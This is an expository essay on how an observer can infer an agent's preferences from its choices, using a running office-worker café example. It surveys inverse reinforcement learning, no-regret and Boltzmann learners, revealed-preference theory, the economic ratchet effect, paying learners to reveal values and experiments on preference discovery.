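Knowing the starting point would not have helped with the learner that Jacq and colleagues studied, because its improvements were the same with or without shaping. It computes the exact value of each action under its old policy, so it has no starting estimates for shaping to interact with.

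Shaping can greatly affect how an agent learns. Wiewiora points out that a learner whose starting estimates are too low may take exponentially longer to find a goal as the numbers of states and actions grow, while optimistic estimates can keep the time manageable. In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) used shaping to help a learner that explores by upper confidence bounds, and proved a better regret bound than it has without shaping. So an observer may see clearly that something is guiding the learner, but can't tell whether it is the learner's rewards or its expectations.

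An engineer can look up a program's starting estimates in its training log, but a newcomer to a district may have read reviews or talked to friends, so her colleague would have to ask her what she expected before her first lunch there.

### Learners with an unknown rule

If the colleague knows only that the office worker is a no-regret learner, he can be sure of learning which café is best but nothing more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this with a learner who always takes the same action. Imagine that the office worker goes to A every day. She has no regret whether all three cafés are worth 1/3 or A is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the colleague's estimates must be too. The distance between the two sets of rewards, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is about 0.82, so any estimate is at least about 0.41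 from one of them. Over $T$ days, his total error in at least one of the two cases is therefore at least about $0.41T$, which means his average daily error there is at least about 0.41 however long he watches.

One could object that this woman hasn't learned anything and was simply lucky. The paper's definition of a no-regret learner allows for this, because it requires only that her regret be low with the rewards she actually faces. A stricter definition would require her to do well whatever the rewards turn out to be.

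That wouldn't help the colleague. In the paper's setting, an option gives the same reward every time, so a newcomer could try each café once and then stay with the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, her total regret could never exceed 2, yet she would reveal only her favourite. When rewards vary from day to day, the explore-then-commit learner described earlier causes the same problem.

The favourite itself is easy to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the observer guess each day that the best option is the one the learner chose the day before. Anyone who followed these guesses would lose each day what the learner lost the day before. The first guess has no earlier choice to copy, and it can add at most 1 to the total loss. In the café example, the office worker's regret is 12 after 36 days, so someone who followed her colleague's guesses would have lost at most 13. The colleague can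 make these guesses without knowing anything about how she learns. In a task with many states, he remembers her last action in each state, and the first guesses add at most 1 per state.

### When learning only adds error

Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtained a stronger result for a learner who keeps making random choices. At each step, she follows a Boltzmann policy with a fixed beta, based on her current reward estimates, which gradually approach the true rewards.

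The observer's method ignores the fact that she is learning. He works out the share of her choices that went to each option and treats the shares as if they came from a settled Boltzmann agent. If $p_t(a)$ is option $a$'s share by time $t$ and there are $K$ options, his estimate is

$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\right).$$

Subtracting the average makes the estimates add up to zero, which sets their overall level arbitrarily.

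With high probability, the error in this estimate is at most roughly

$$\frac{2}{\beta\kappa_t}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2KT/\epsilon)}{t}} + \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\,\frac{f(t)}{t}.$$

Here $T$ is the total number of choices, $\epsilon$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $f(t)$ is a limit on the sum of the learner's own errors up to time $t$. The symbol $\kappa_t$ is the smallest probability of any option, either in the shares so far or in her eventual policy. The first term comes from chance variation in her choices and would remain even if she had settled, while the second is present only because she is still learning.

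For example, suppose that the office worker has a beta of 2 and chooses evenly among the cafés for her first 100 lunches, while she is learning, then adopts her eventual policy. After 200 lunches, she has eaten about 50 per cent of them at A, 29 per cent at B and 21 per cent at C. Her colleague would estimate that B is 0.27 worse than A and C is 0.43 worse, when the true gaps are 0.5 and 1. After 1,000 lunches, he would estimate gaps of 0.46 and 0.86. If he ignored the first 100 lunches, he would estimate both gaps correctly, apart from chance variation.

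All the useful information here comes from the randomness that remains after she has learned. The errors are divided by $\kappa_t$, so the guarantee becomes useless if she hardly ever chooses some option. With a beta of 10, she eventually chooses C 0.0045 per cent of the time, and dividing by that share multiplies the errors by about 22,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that Boltzmann choice represents an agent's inability to choose perfectly, not exploration.

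This is consistent with the bandit results described earlier, because Guo and colleagues' observer knew the learner's rule, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for a method that would work for every no-regret learner, including those whose choices don't depend on the gaps. Guo and colleagues' lower bound supports the same conclusion in the extreme case where the learner never tries an option, because the observer's error for that option does not shrink however long he watches.

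### Could she be seeking what she dislikes?

A learning rule is an assumption about how an agent's preferences produce its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could infer without assuming any such rule. Their term *planner* means whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including the agent's mistakes and biases. The observer must infer both the planner and the reward function from the policy.

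Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the rewards are. If the office worker would go to A regardless of what she liked, her going there is no evidence of what she likes.

Such a planner seems far-fetched, so it is tempting to choose the simplest explanation of her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. They found three absurd explanations that are close to the simplest possible:

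- She wants nothing and follows her policy anyway.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any of these needs only a description of her policy and a few more instructions, and no explanation can be much shorter than the policy it has to generate.

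They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex. It would have to specify each human bias precisely, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, which suggests that the policy alone doesn't determine it.

This step is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann present its conclusion as a conjecture. Their examples show that the reasonable explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might well contain her actual desires and biases. Since the three absurd explanations have to include a description of that behaviour, they would then be no simpler than the reasonable one.

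But that reply doesn't address another of their results. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the reasonable explanation and have the planner pursue the opposite of what is rewarded, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour is the same. The new explanation is hardly any longer than the old one, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either.

Watching someone learn doesn't show whether she seeks or avoids what she likes. The colleague saw the office worker drop C after four lunches and B after sixteen. She would have done the same if she liked C best and always moved away from whatever she enjoyed, so he can't be sure of the natural conclusion that she liked C least. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their results also cover agents whose actions depend on their whole history, because we can treat that history as part of the state. Learners are such agents. Watching her in other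 environments wouldn't help either, since she would act the same way in all of them under either explanation.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about this result, compares it with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either, and the post concludes that their relative probability doesn't matter in practice. The colleague could likewise use either explanation to predict where the office worker will eat. But if he wants to treat her to a lunch she will enjoy, he should choose A under one explanation and C under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

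The colleague can avoid the problem by making the modest assumption that she is more likely to go back to a café after a lunch she enjoyed. This rules out the reversed explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and argue that they can't come from observation alone. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Every method in the last two sections also relies on one, because the observer takes a learning rule for granted.

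### Learners who hide what they want

So far, we have assumed that the agent doesn't care whether anyone is watching. In practice, people often know that someone will use their early choices to decide how to treat them later, and this gives them a reason to disguise those choices.

Economists call one form of this the *ratchet effect*. Managers in centrally planned economies knew that if their factory did well one year, the planner would set a higher target the next, so they produced less than they could. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, analysed this as a two-period game. The firm knows whether it is productive, but the planner doesn't. In each period, the planner offers a payment that depends on output, and the firm decides how much to produce. The planner can't promise to ignore what the first period reveals.

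To see why a productive firm might pretend to be unproductive, suppose that producing $y$ units costs an unproductive firm $y^2/2$ and a productive one $y^2/4$. The planner thinks both types equally likely and offers 0.86 per unit, minus a fixed charge of 0.37. An unproductive firm then produces 0.86 units and just breaks even. (These are the best terms for a planner who thinks only about the current period, values each unit of output at 2 and loses 2 for every 1 paid out.)

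A productive firm that thought only about the first period would produce 1.71 units and make a profit of 0.37. But the planner would then know it was productive and offer terms in the second period that left it with no profit. If the firm produces only 0.86 units, its first-period profit falls to 0.18. A planner who takes it for an unproductive firm will then offer 1 per unit minus a charge of 0.5, and on those terms the firm can make 0.5. Over the two periods, the firm makes 0.68 if it hides its productivity and 0.37 if it doesn't.

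If the planner expects this, low output in the first period is weak evidence that a firm is unproductive. In the second period, the firm has no later period to consider, so it maximises its profit. The observer then learns more from late behaviour than from early behaviour, the reverse of the claim about learning. Freixas and colleagues showed that the planner may offer first-period terms that would be wasteful if there were only one period, to induce firms to reveal how productive they are.

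With a longer relationship, the observer may never find out. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri studied a firm and a worker who may deal with each other forever. Only the worker knows how productive she is. They considered what happens as both become extremely patient. If the worker is unlikely to be productive, the firm offers the same terms to productive and unproductive workers and never learns which it has. If she is likely to be productive, the firm offers terms that drive out an unproductive worker at the start.

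People do hide their ability in experiments, but competition can reduce this. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, found a substantial ratchet effect without competition in the labour market. The effect almost disappeared when they introduced competition, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. Presumably a worker has less reason to hide her ability if a rival firm would pay for it.

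### People who exaggerate in order to teach

Someone who wants an observer to understand her may deliberately make her preferences obvious. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people doing a task with people demonstrating it to someone else. Both groups knew the rewards, so neither was still learning them.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal. The others, the demonstrators, earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who didn't know which goal was correct, did after watching them. Several routes were equally short, but some passed close to another goal and so looked at first as if they might lead there. The demonstrators took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

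The second experiment used a grid with squares in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points for every square entered, and participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were just doing the task took efficient routes. The demonstrators went out of their way to cross safe squares of different colours, and sometimes went back and forth over them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others, and the two groups won about the same number of points.

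Ho and colleagues predicted this with a model in which the demonstrator imagines an observer who assumes she is just doing the task. She works out how strongly each route would make the observer believe in the true reward function, and favours the routes that would convince him most.

They also gave the routes to a standard algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the person is just doing the task. The algorithm estimated the rewards more accurately from the demonstrators' routes than from the others'. So people with settled knowledge of the rewards can choose to reveal more about them, even when they aren't learning.

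Ho and colleagues made the algorithm's task easier by not allowing it to give any coloured square a positive reward. Without that restriction, it could have inferred that someone who repeatedly crossed the orange squares enjoyed them, when she only wanted to show that they were safe.

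## Is it learning that reveals preferences, or any change in circumstances?

Suppose the office worker settled on A years ago, and A now starts to raise its prices. She stays until a lunch there costs £5 more than it used to, then moves to B. A colleague who never saw her learn can infer that she had liked A better than B by about £5 a lunch. So perhaps preferences show whenever circumstances change, and learning is only one source of change.

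The upper-confidence-bound learner fits this explanation well. The bonus she gives a café she has rarely tried has the same effect as a discount there. The colleague can read a discount off the menu, but he can calculate the bonus only if he knows her learning rule. An explore-then-commit learner gives no such bonus, so she weighs nothing against her preferences while she explores, and her random choices reveal almost nothing about them.

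### What a change in prices reveals

Economists have mostly studied changes in prices. Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend each week and buys five each of two goods priced at 1. She may like to spend half her money on each good. She may want the goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Or she may regard them as perfect substitutes and happen to split her money evenly. An observer could watch her make the same purchase forever without being able to tell which explanation is right.

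Now the price of the first good doubles and her income rises to 15, so that she can still just afford five of each.

| Her taste | Prices 1 and 1, income 10 | Prices 2 and 1, income 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spending on each good | (5, 5) | (3.75, 7.5) |
| Fixed proportions | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Perfect substitutes | (5, 5), or any other ten units | (0, 15) |

One purchase at the new prices shows which of the three tastes a shopper has. But a real shopper may have none of them, so economists also wanted to know what they could infer from purchases in general.

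Samuelson began with the *weak axiom*, which says that if she buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, she will not buy the other when she can afford the first. As *Remarks on the Afriat's theorem and the Monge-Kantorovich problem* (2013) recounts, Houthakker introduced a stronger axiom, which covers chains of purchases as well as pairs, and Sydney Afriat then worked out what it takes for some utility function to explain a finite list of purchases. The version now in common use is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, which allows for ties. Let $p_i$ be the prices on occasion $i$ and $x_i$ the bundle she buys, so that $p_i\cdot x_j$ is what bundle $j$ would cost at those prices. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) states the condition for any sequence of $k$ purchases:

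$$\text{if } p_i\cdot x_{i+1}\le p_i\cdot x_i \text{ for } i=1,\dots,k-1,\ \text{ then } p_k\cdot x_1\ge p_k\cdot x_k.$$

If she could have afforded the next bundle at every step, then the first bundle must have cost at least as much as the last one at the prices she faced when she bought the last one.

Suppose she buys (7, 1) at the new prices. It costs 15, so she could have bought (5, 5) instead. At the old prices (7, 1) cost only 8, and she turned it down when she had 10 to spend. No stable preference for having more of both goods explains both choices. The same is true if she spends the 15 on any other combination with more than five of the first good. Her purchase at the old prices therefore rules out a third of her new options in advance, but she could still buy any amount of the first good from zero to five, which includes all three predictions in the table.

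If prices and income never change and she spends all her money, she cannot violate the condition, because every bundle she buys costs the same and none is strictly cheaper than another. An observer therefore could not find out whether she has stable preferences, let alone what they are.

Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases meets the condition exactly when some utility function explains it. The function can always be continuous, strictly increasing and concave, which means roughly that extra units never add more than earlier ones did. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey, builds it by finding a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each purchase, such that every pair of purchases satisfies

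$$u_s \le u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t).$$

The utility of any bundle $x$ is then the smallest value of $u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x-x_t)$ over all the purchases. The hard part of the proof is showing that suitable numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t$ exist whenever the purchases are consistent, which Krishnamurthy does by adding one purchase at a time. As *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes, any shopper who would always like a little more meets the condition, so it is remarkable that it guarantees such a well-behaved function.

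This is of limited help to an observer because different tastes can explain the same purchases. If the shopper buys (5, 5) and then (3.75, 7.5), Afriat's method can produce a utility function equal to the smaller of $x+y+4$ and $2x+y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the quantities of the two goods. This function explains both purchases, and so does a taste for equal spending. If the prices then change to 1 and 2 with an income of 15, someone who likes equal spending will buy (7.5, 3.75), while someone with the constructed function will buy (15, 0). The first price change ruled out two of the three tastes in the table, but infinitely many others still fit. Even a given ranking of bundles doesn't determine the utilities, because any increasing transformation of them explains the same purchases, as *Adversarial Radar Inference* (2020) points out.

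Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, distinguish explaining past purchases from predicting new ones. They cite a proof by Beigman and Vohra that if the utility function can be any increasing function, no method can guarantee useful predictions from a finite number of purchases. Prediction becomes possible when the utility function is restricted. In their simplest case, a bundle's value is a weighted sum of the quantities, and the shopper can buy at most one unit of each good. If she buys more of good $i$ than of good $j$, her value for $i$ divided by her value for $j$ must be at least the ratio of their prices. Each new set of prices can narrow the range for some of these ratios. For ten goods and an error rate of 5 per cent, their formula gives about 15,000 purchases.

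Their guarantee covers only future prices and budgets drawn from the same distribution as the past ones. An observer who has seen the shopper buy at only one set of prices can predict perfectly what she will buy at those prices and still know almost nothing about what she would buy at others.

### When do the choices settle the matter?

With enough variety, an observer can find the true preference. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, imagine that Alice repeatedly offers Bob a choice between two things and looks for a preference that fits his answers. They proved that, whichever fitting preference she picks at each stage, her picks converge on Bob's true preference if three conditions hold (along with a technical one about the set of things on offer):

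- *Her questions cover the ground.* The things she offers come arbitrarily close to everything Bob might have a preference about, and she eventually offers every pair of them.
- *The candidate preferences are locally strict.* If $x$ is at least as good as $y$, there must be things very similar to $x$ and $y$ such that the first is strictly better than the second. This rules out broad regions of indifference. Without a restriction of this kind, Alice could explain any answers by saying that Bob doesn't care about anything.
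- *The set of candidates is closed.* If some candidates get closer and closer to a limit, the limit must be a candidate too.

Chambers and colleagues show why the last condition matters. Suppose Bob prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and Alice never offers him exactly 0. She can fit all his answers with a preference that ranks 0 equal to 1, falls steeply to a low point just above 0 and then rises. As her data grow, she has to move the low point closer to 0 but never has to remove it. In the limit, she concludes that Bob likes 0 as much as any other number. She can avoid this by considering only a closed set of locally strict preferences, such as those of people who discount future consumption and whose enjoyment of each extra unit lies between fixed limits.

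Bob may also make mistakes. Alice can then choose the candidate that disagrees with the fewest of his answers, and Chambers and colleagues proved that this works as long as he is always more likely to choose what he prefers than what he doesn't. She doesn't need to know how often he goes wrong or why, because she wants only a ranking. An observer of a Boltzmann agent has to know beta to measure the gaps. If some of Alice's offers are lotteries, the ranking also reveals how strong Bob's preferences are, as in the earlier example of a ticket that might send the office worker to A or to C.

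### Changing a settled agent's surroundings

The same approach works when decisions unfold over time, even if the agent always takes the best action. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environment. They assume that the agent's reward depends only on the state it reaches, and that the observer sees its entire optimal policy in each environment. No experiment can determine the level and scale of the rewards, which don't affect behaviour in any environment, or rule out that the agent has no preferences at all. An observer who completely controls where each action leads can resolve every other ambiguity.

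He first puts the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in its pair. The agent goes to whichever is better. Each round of pairing halves the candidates for the best state, so he can find the best of 100 states in seven environments and the worst in another seven. In each remaining state, he then has the agent choose between staying there for good and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state. If it takes the gamble, he worsens the odds in the next environment, and if it stays, he improves them. He can do this for every state at once. Seven rounds of halving are enough to find each reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the whole procedure takes about 21 environments. In general, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error.

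Nobody has this much control over a real person or animal, so Amin and Singh also considered an observer who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest path to one square may also like another, less valuable square. In their example, the observer can find this out by moving the walls until the first square is at least 11 steps away and the second is at most 4. The agent then goes to the second. The observer's best plan is hard to compute, but Amin and Singh proved that he can do nearly as well, with somewhat more experiments, by always picking the environment that is sure to rule out the most reward functions.

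In simulated 10-by-10 mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. An observer who saw the agent's complete policy in only one maze typically misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5, even with the best of the many mazes and settings tried.

For an agent that keeps some randomness, two environments can be enough. As Cao and colleagues showed, one environment leaves an unknown value $V$ for each state. If the same rewards apply in a second environment, the observer can write down the reward in both and set the two expressions equal:

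$$\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]=\lambda\log\tilde\pi(a\mid s)+\tilde V(s)-\tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde V(s')].$$

Symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknown values. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine every reward up to one constant added to all of them. With three or more actions there are more equations than unknowns, so there may be no solution, which would be a sign that the rewards were not the same in both environments.

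The closing of the park, described earlier, is a change in circumstances that reveals preferences learning can leave hidden. While the park is open, the office worker eats at B 37 times for every 100 lunches at A. With beta equal to 2, this puts B behind by $0.5\log(100/37)$, or about 0.5. When the park closes, she eats at B only 6 times for every 100 lunches at A, so B is now behind by 1.4. The difference of 0.9 is the discounted value of the walk, so the walk is worth 1 to her and lunch at B is worth 1.4 less than lunch at A. Jacq and colleagues' learner could have improved her policy indefinitely without revealing these values, because potential shaping leaves each of her improvements unchanged.

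A difference in patience can also reveal preferences. Suppose a second person has the same tastes as the office worker but a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9. With the park open, the second person would eat at B 17 times for every 100 lunches at A. If neither of them cared about the walk, both would eat at B 37 times for every 100 lunches at A. To use this comparison, the colleague would have to know both discount factors and that the two people have the same tastes, which may be harder to establish than what he wants to find out.

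Rolland, Viano and colleagues, in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether the environments differ enough to identify the rewards. Arrange the coefficients of the unknown values in a table with $nk$ rows and $2n$ columns. The rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if the table's *rank*, the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a combination of the others, is $2n-1$. If only the discount factor differs, the available actions must also lead to sufficiently different places. In simulations using randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was the required 35 in all 100 attempts.

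Two environments can pass the test and still be too similar to be useful. Suppose the council closes the park at random on one day in a hundred, rather than permanently, and the office worker finds out only after lunch. For every 100 lunches at A, her lunches at B would fall from about 36.8 to 36.1. If C is not an option, the colleague would have to watch about 126,000 lunches under each arrangement for the change to be twice its standard error.

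Some rewards stay hidden in every environment. Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts is enough to identify the rewards fully if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. The office worker may prefer sunny days to rainy ones, but she can't change the weather, so this preference doesn't affect her choices. The colleague can therefore often predict her behaviour without knowing this preference. In a simulated grid with wind, observing four experts, each under a different wind pattern, was enough to predict the best policy under new patterns, although the rewards remained ambiguous.

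An observer can also learn about preferences by changing his own behaviour. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who announces a policy and a follower who responds with a Boltzmann policy and isn't learning. Their main example is a ranger who patrols a reserve and wants to understand a poacher. Suppose the ranger patrols the north on half of all nights. The poacher might value hunting there at 4 on unpatrolled nights and −2 on patrolled ones, or at 2 and 0. Both average 1, so he would behave the same in either case. If the ranger cut the patrols to one night in ten, the averages would be 3.4 and 1.8, and the poacher's behaviour would differ between the two cases.

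Bergerault and colleagues proved that for some games, a leader who sticks to a single policy can't be guaranteed to find a nearly optimal one more than half the time, whichever policy she sticks to and however much data she collects. Their method instead picks the policy that should draw the most informative responses, given what she has inferred so far. Her loss from the remaining errors shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ responses, and no method can do much better. The guarantee requires a preliminary phase whose length grows exponentially with how consistently the follower picks his best option, since a consistent follower seldom reveals anything about his other options. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the method did about as well as or better than all the alternatives, including some that learned from a leader who was already playing an equilibrium policy.

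### Paying an agent that is still learning

An observer can also change the circumstances of an agent that hasn't settled. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' pessimistic result for no-regret learners relied on someone who eats at A every day and has no regret because A happens to be best. If the colleague pays her enough to eat at B, staying at A causes regret. So if she is a no-regret learner under every pattern of rewards, including those with payments, she must eventually respond to the payment.

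Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, used this to recover the preferences of any such learner. With a settled agent who responds at once, one can vary the payment for B and find the level at which she switches. But a learner's choices also depend on her past experience. If she has spent months finding out that A is best, she may take a long time to notice that B now pays more. And if she has done better so far than she could have at any one café, she can choose badly for a while and still have no regret overall, so her choices during that time need not reveal anything about her preferences.

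Zhang and colleagues instead have the observer continually work against her preferences. He first pays 1 for each option. After each choice, he slightly lowers the payment for the option she took and raises the others, keeping the total at $m$ for $m$ options. For a planned 30,000 lunches at three cafés, he would use their formula to lower A's payment by 0.0067 after each visit to A and raise each of the other two by 0.0033. After 50 lunches in a row at A, the payments for A and B would be 0.67 and 1.17, which exactly offsets her preference for A. When she notices and starts going to B, he lowers the payment for B.

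The payments average close to 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C. With these payments all three cafés are worth 1.5 to her, so the differences between the payments equal the gaps between the cafés' values. The observer doesn't need to know how she learns, but he has to pay about 1 a day on average, as much as a lunch at A is worth to her. The payments also lead her to divide her time about equally between the cafés, although left to herself she would nearly always go to A.

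The method also works for several learners whose rewards depend on each other's actions. The observer studies one learner at a time and pays the others to hold their actions fixed. He also sends each learner a signal showing her current role, and the theorem requires each learner to have little regret for each signal separately. He recovers how a learner's own actions compare, given what the others do, but not how much she likes or dislikes what the others do.

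*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) uses such signals to make the obvious method work. Whenever the observer changes the payments, he gives the learner a new *context*, and she starts learning again from nothing. He can then test two payments for B, one on either side of his best guess at the gap. If she chooses B at least three-quarters of the time, the payment was probably more than the gap. If she chooses B at most a quarter of the time, the payment was probably less. The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of options, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for a single learner it grows with the cube of that number.

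The guarantee still requires many observations. Suppose the learner's total regret after $T$ rounds in a context is at most $C\sqrt{T}$. If $C$ is 1, the lowest value they consider, the colleague would first watch 256 lunches with a payment of 0.25 for B and another 256 with a payment of 0.75. He could then conclude only that the gap is between 0.17 and 0.83. To narrow this range to less than 0.1, he would need about 53,000 lunches. It would also be hard to get a person to forget everything she knew about the cafés each time he changed the payments. Software agents can do both. Zhang and colleagues and Yorulmaz and Başar both have such agents in mind, since they go on to use the inferred preferences to steer groups of agents towards outcomes the observer wants.

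Yorulmaz and Başar extend the method to games with several moves, in which the observer sees only how each game turned out. The observer recovers how much better one action is than another, including everything that follows. This difference is enough for steering, but as with a settled Boltzmann agent, it doesn't separate the value of the action itself from the value of its consequences.

### Watching or intervening

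The approaches differ most in how hard it is to improve on a first estimate.

| What the observer does | What he must know about the agent | What he needs to halve his error |
|---|---|---|
| Watches an efficient bandit learner | Her learning rule | $10^{16}$ choices instead of 10,000 |
| Pays a learner (Zhang and colleagues; Yorulmaz and Başar) | A limit on her regret | Four times as many choices |
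| Varies his own policy towards a settled, noisy agent (Bergerault and colleagues) | How random she is, and which features matter to her | Four times as many choices |
| Designs environments for a settled agent that never errs (Amin and Singh) | That she acts optimally | One more environment |

An observer who can change an agent's circumstances at will should prefer an agent that has finished learning. A settled agent that never makes mistakes responds fully to each change, so the observer can halve the remaining uncertainty every time. Progress is slower with an agent that is still learning. Zhang and colleagues proved that the observer then needs at least $C^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ rounds to guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$, because until then the learner's permitted regret is large enough to hide differences of that size. Part of the settled agent's advantage comes from making no mistakes,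 since a settled agent that does make them also has to make four times as many choices for the observer to halve the error.

Watching requires no payments, leaves the agent's behaviour alone, and can be quicker at first. An observer who knows that the office worker uses successive elimination and plans for 10,000 lunches can estimate B's gap to within about 0.08 when she drops B, after about 660 lunches. With payments he might need 53,000 lunches, although that figure is a worst-case guarantee and 660 is a typical result. But his estimate from watching relies on knowing her rule, and can be out by a factor of two if he is wrong about it.

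The rival explanation, that any change in circumstances can reveal preferences, is largely right. An observer can measure a preference when it competes with something measurable, such as a price, a distance, a gamble or a learner's uncertainty. Learning matters most when nothing else varies, as with the Danish tax on new cars, which seldom changed much. It can also provide comparisons that no one arranged, since a newcomer tries all three cafés without being paid to.

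In practice, a change in circumstances often starts a new period of learning. Rolland and colleagues suggest that instead of finding several experts, an observer could follow one expert whose environment changes over time, as it constantly does in finance. Their equations assume that she acts optimally after each change. If A closes and the office worker has to find out what she thinks of a new café, her first weeks there will not fit that assumption, and a colleague who treats them as settled behaviour will misread her, as Giles and Chan's observer misread a learner. (A later section looks at what happens when events such as strikes break people's habits.)

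## Do people's choices match their preferences better before or after practice?

During her first 36 days in the district, the office worker eats 16 times at A, the café she likes best, and 16 times at B. A colleague who judged her preferences by these visits alone would conclude that she likes the two equally. Many economists would tell him to ignore these early visits, because people who are new to a task make mistakes that they later correct.

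The economist Charles Plott named this view the *discovered preference hypothesis* in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) explains that under this hypothesis each person has coherent preferences, but biases can keep her decisions in an unfamiliar task from revealing them. With enough incentive and experience, she arrives at "considered choices" that reflect the preferences she had all along. If this is right, an observer who wants to learn her preferences should wait until she has practised.

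Even if Plott is right, early behaviour can still be informative. The office worker's early lunches match her preferences less well than her later ones, but a colleague who knows how she decides when to drop a café can learn more from them. Plott's hypothesis does raise a different problem for the colleague. If a newcomer's choices depend mostly on confusion, or on how someone happened to word a question, they don't follow any rule of exploration that he could use to infer the newcomer's preferences.

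What she is learning also matters. She may be learning what she likes, such as whether she enjoys the curry at B, or she may already know she enjoys it and be learning how to get it, for instance that B sells out by one o'clock. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, call the first "value learning" and the second "institutional learning", terms they take from Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*. If she is only learning how to get what she wants, her preferences don't change. Most market experiments test institutional learning.

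### Do repeated markets remove mistakes?

Plott's hypothesis predicts that inconsistencies in a person's choices will fade with practice. One such inconsistency, often called the *endowment effect*, is that people usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. If the thing has a definite value to them, the two amounts should be nearly equal. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that the economist John List studied this gap among sports-card traders and found it was smallest for those with the most experience.

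This fits the prediction, but comparing traders doesn't by itself rule out that people with a small gap are more likely to become regular traders. List also found that professional dealers were still prone to a different mistake, valuing a better bundle below a worse one.

Loomes and colleagues divided 175 students into groups of five or seven. The students bid to buy two bets in some auctions and offered to sell them in others. The long shot gave a 19 per cent chance of £18, and the safer bet gave an 81 per cent chance of £4. Each group went through each auction six times, and the group's median bid or asking price set the price. After each round, the students learned the price and whether they had traded. At the end, they chose directly between the two bets.

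The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, as Plott would expect. In the first round, both bets had higher prices when the students were selling than when they were buying. By the sixth, the difference in market prices was no longer statistically significant. Individual students still asked for more than they bid, but by less than before.

Another inconsistency, called *preference reversal*, hardly changed with practice. It occurs when someone chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the long shot. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safer bet, was much rarer. If people were merely careless, the two would be about equally common.

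| Prices from | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling, round 1 | 49 students | 10 students |
| Selling, round 6 | 42 | 19 |
| Buying, round 1 | 39 | 10 |
| Buying, round 6 | 41 | 12 |

The selling prices became a little less lopsided, but the total number of inconsistent students rose slightly, from 59 to 61 for selling and from 49 to 53 for buying. The students' prices after practice predicted their choices no better than their first prices did. A defender of Plott could reply that six rounds is not much practice.

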